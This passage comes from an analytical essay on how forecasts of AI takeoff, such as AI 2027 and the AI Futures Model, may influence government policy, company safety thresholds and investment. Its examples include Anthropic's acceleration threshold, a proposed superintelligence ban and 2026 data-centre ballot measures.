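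*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Morgenstern. It proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how much predictions influence events. But it defines accuracy statistically, so observers can check it only over many predictions, and takeoff will presumably happen once.

### The reception of AI 2027

Showing that a forecast changed someone's actions requires knowing what they would have done without it. Nobody has run an experiment on how AI forecasts affect governments, so the best clues are the order of events and the reasons people gave.

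In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked about pausing AI development, Vance wondered whether China would pause too. Two months later the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. President Trump had ordered the plan in January, before *AI 2027* came out, so the plan's timing doesn't show that the forecast, which was written as a warning, helped to speed up the race. The interview strongly suggests that Vance paid attention to the forecast, but it is weak evidence that the forecast changed policy.

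Later revisions also reached a wide audience. After the project moved its dates later in December 2025, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the change. The defence press covered the move to earlier dates in November 2026, when *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive the following year. If published dates strongly affect policy, governments should have acted with slightly less urgency after the first revision and more after the second. This would be worth checking, but so much else happened in AI during 2026 that the result would be hard to interpret.

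### The November call for a pause

The project advocated an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. It argued that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. In the alarm example, this was an attempt to raise the response to a short forecast above 0.5. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause at about the same time, and notes that such collective action would make the forecast dates later.

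Anthropic's shares were due to go on public sale nine days after the project's call (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). In early December the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing the most advanced AI work. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the essay set out what legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

The forecast and the essay may have had a common cause and little influence on each other. Brinsa reports that Amodei had already called in September for the industry to slow down, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He could see Anthropic's internal results long before the forecasters learned about them from METR.

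It is hard to tell what prompted politicians who acted after November, for a similar reason. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's estimate that the pace had doubled was the biggest single influence on their new forecast. The Associated Press had covered that estimate the day it came out, in a story that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A senator who became alarmed in late November could have been reacting to METR's estimate, to the forecast based on it, or to both.

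### A safety threshold that depends on a forecast

Anthropic has made its own expectations part of its safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. Brinsa adds that the private version of the report put the acceleration just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that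 the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then.

In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its review and its estimate of the acceleration on November 5. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, a conclusion it based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

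Outside scrutiny may have hastened that decision. METR had been working with Anthropic since August, so the company could have known its reviewers' views before they were public. But Anthropic's own results were also changing, and its August estimate was so close to two that a little new evidence could have been enough.

A threshold that counts expected acceleration lets a company act before it has proof. Waiting for proof may mean acting too late, since METR needed eleven weeks to assess a pace that had started to rise a year earlier. But the company both makes the forecast and bears the consequences of crossing the threshold, and when the estimate is just below two, a small change in judgment determines whether the threshold is crossed. The wording also leaves room for judgment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company had replaced simpler definitions of its thresholds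 with more detailed ones.

A sharp threshold can also produce the kind of jump that ruled out a correct forecast for Holmes. Suppose a company promises to slow its research whenever it forecasts a pace of 2 or more, and the pace would be 2.2 without the slowdown and 1.8 with it. A forecast of 2 or more then leads to a pace of 1.8, while any lower forecast leads to a pace of 2.2, so no forecast the company publishes will be correct.

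The company can avoid this by applying the threshold to a forecast of what the pace would be if it took no action. That forecast stays at 2.2 whatever the company then does. If the company slows down, nobody will observe a pace of 2.2, so critics may call the slowdown a false alarm. An outside reviewer such as METR would have to judge the forecast by the evidence behind it.

### A proposed ban, and votes about water

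In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI in the United States. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

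The bill makes sense only if superintelligence is possible, so its sponsors must accept some forecast. But the date may not matter much to them, since someone who expects superintelligence in fifteen years can support a ban as firmly as someone who expects it in two. If most supporters think this way, AI forecasting has influenced policy by persuading people that superintelligence is coming, and changing the forecast date by a year or two would have little effect. In the alarm example, the number multiplying (10 − P) would be close to zero.

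The bill came two months before METR's estimate and the forecasts for 2027, so neither can have prompted it. They are more likely to have prompted Casar's narrower ban, which targets the feedback loop that METR had tried to measure, but he was already a sponsor of the broader bill.

Other restrictions on AI have little to do with forecasts. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres, which house AI companies' chips. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and the industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

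These votes could slow AI if companies can't easily build elsewhere. But a voter worried about her water supply would probably vote the same way if takeoff were thirty years off. Her vote raises the 3 or the 6 in the examples, the times the milestone would take without any forecast. A modeller who mistook such votes for alarm about takeoff would overestimate how much a shorter forecast slows AI.

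### Investment justified by expected progress

The clearest evidence that expectations affect AI comes from investment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviews Anthropic's prospectus and puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. A company commits that much only if it expects to grow enormously. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

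Anthropic is therefore asking investors to fund the feedback loop that takeoff modellers are trying to forecast. If investors provide the money because they believe in the loop, the company can buy more chips, which makes the loop more likely. This is a real case of the excitement example, although the company's willingness to invest comes from its own expectations. Mowshowitz's description of the prospectus gives no evidence that a published takeoff model persuaded anyone. The commitments also came before the November forecasts, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26.

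Mowshowitz says Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company with that policy is a tracker in Palacio-Vera's sense. If every leading company has it, a forecast that they will all race, or all pause, can come true because they believe it. A warning about 2027 might then make each company hurry because it expects its rivals to. *AI 2027* called for an industry-wide pause, which is the only kind such companies would accept. To get it, somebody has to convince each company that the others will stop, and a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't do that.

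Takeoff models can easily miss this effect. The AI Futures Model takes the future path of compute as an exogenous input. Lifland and colleagues mention that, as of August 2026, the team had not updated this path since December 2025, and that Halstead's expectations for AI investment had risen over that period. If forecasts helped attract some of that money, the model would reflect this only after someone entered a new path. The forecasters would then move their dates earlier, and might mistake the effect of forecasts for new evidence about the technology.

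The August method based on revenue has a related weakness. It projects the leading company's revenue from progress on Epoch AI's capability index. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the team expects slower growth soon. But the team acknowledges that revenue also depends on, among other things, how much compute a company uses to serve customers. If investors pay for more chips, the company can serve more customers and earn more revenue even if its models are no more capable, and a forecaster who relies on revenue could mistake the effect of investors' excitement for progress in capability.

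### Forecasting progress "as fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that all its future forecasts would assume AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". The team thought this would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. Its supplementary material had implied that earlier forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as regulation, but the team had hardly thought about this, and some members had assumed the forecasts excluded such slowdowns.

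The change was an improvement, because a forecast with a stated condition is better than one that its forecasters interpret differently. But it also makes the project's older dates harder to compare with its newer ones, since a forecaster who until August had allowed for the effects of regulation and then stopped would report an earlier date without having learned anything about AI.

Stating the condition also helps when a forecast alarms governments into acting. A forecaster can publish "three years if nobody slows it down" and remain correct if governments then cause a delay. She can campaign for a pause without hoping that her forecast fails, and she doesn't have to predict elections and treaties, which an AI researcher is unlikely to do well.

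The condition that nobody slows AI down doesn't account for investors' excitement. The speed of AI progress depends on how many chips companies can afford. The team assumes a path for compute that it considers realistic, rather than one where the world spends everything it has on AI, and that path depends on what investors expect. In the excitement example, nobody slows anything down, so the condition holds, but publishing a forecast of six years still brings the milestone forward to four.

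The condition also leaves borderline cases unclear. In November the team used a slightly different one, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A company that holds back a model for two months of safety tests is not going as fast as is feasible, but the delay may not count as a substantial slowdown. It is equally unclear whether it would count if towns rejected data centres because of electricity bills. If the AI researcher has not arrived by the end of 2027, the forecasters could blame such events, and their critics could reply that the forecast was wrong. The team could prevent much of that argument by listing in advance which events would count as a slowdown, and how large they would have to be.

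Readers who are making plans need an unconditional forecast. Suppose a milestone is three years away at full speed, and there is a 40 percent chance of a slowdown that adds four years. The average wait is then 4.6 years. An official deciding when to retrain workers needs to know the chance of a slowdown as well as the three-year estimate. A press headline such as "superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year" leaves out the condition, so many readers will take it as a forecast of what will happen.

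The forecast is more useful to an official who is considering a slowdown, because it gives the time available if nobody acts. She also needs to know what a particular measure would achieve. The August version of the model makes that easier to estimate, because it explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, partly so that the team can estimate the effect of cutting the compute available for AI development. But the model does not predict how companies would respond to the cut, so the user has to supply that prediction.

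The forecast date without a cap also doesn't show how rivals would respond to one. Suppose one country's leading company is three years from the milestone and a cap would add two years. If a foreign company outside the cap is four years away, the cap delays the milestone by only one year. If the foreign government also imposes a cap, the delay could be the full two years. If it spends more instead, the cap might cause almost no delay. The three-year forecast is the same in all these cases, so the official can't use it alone to choose a policy.
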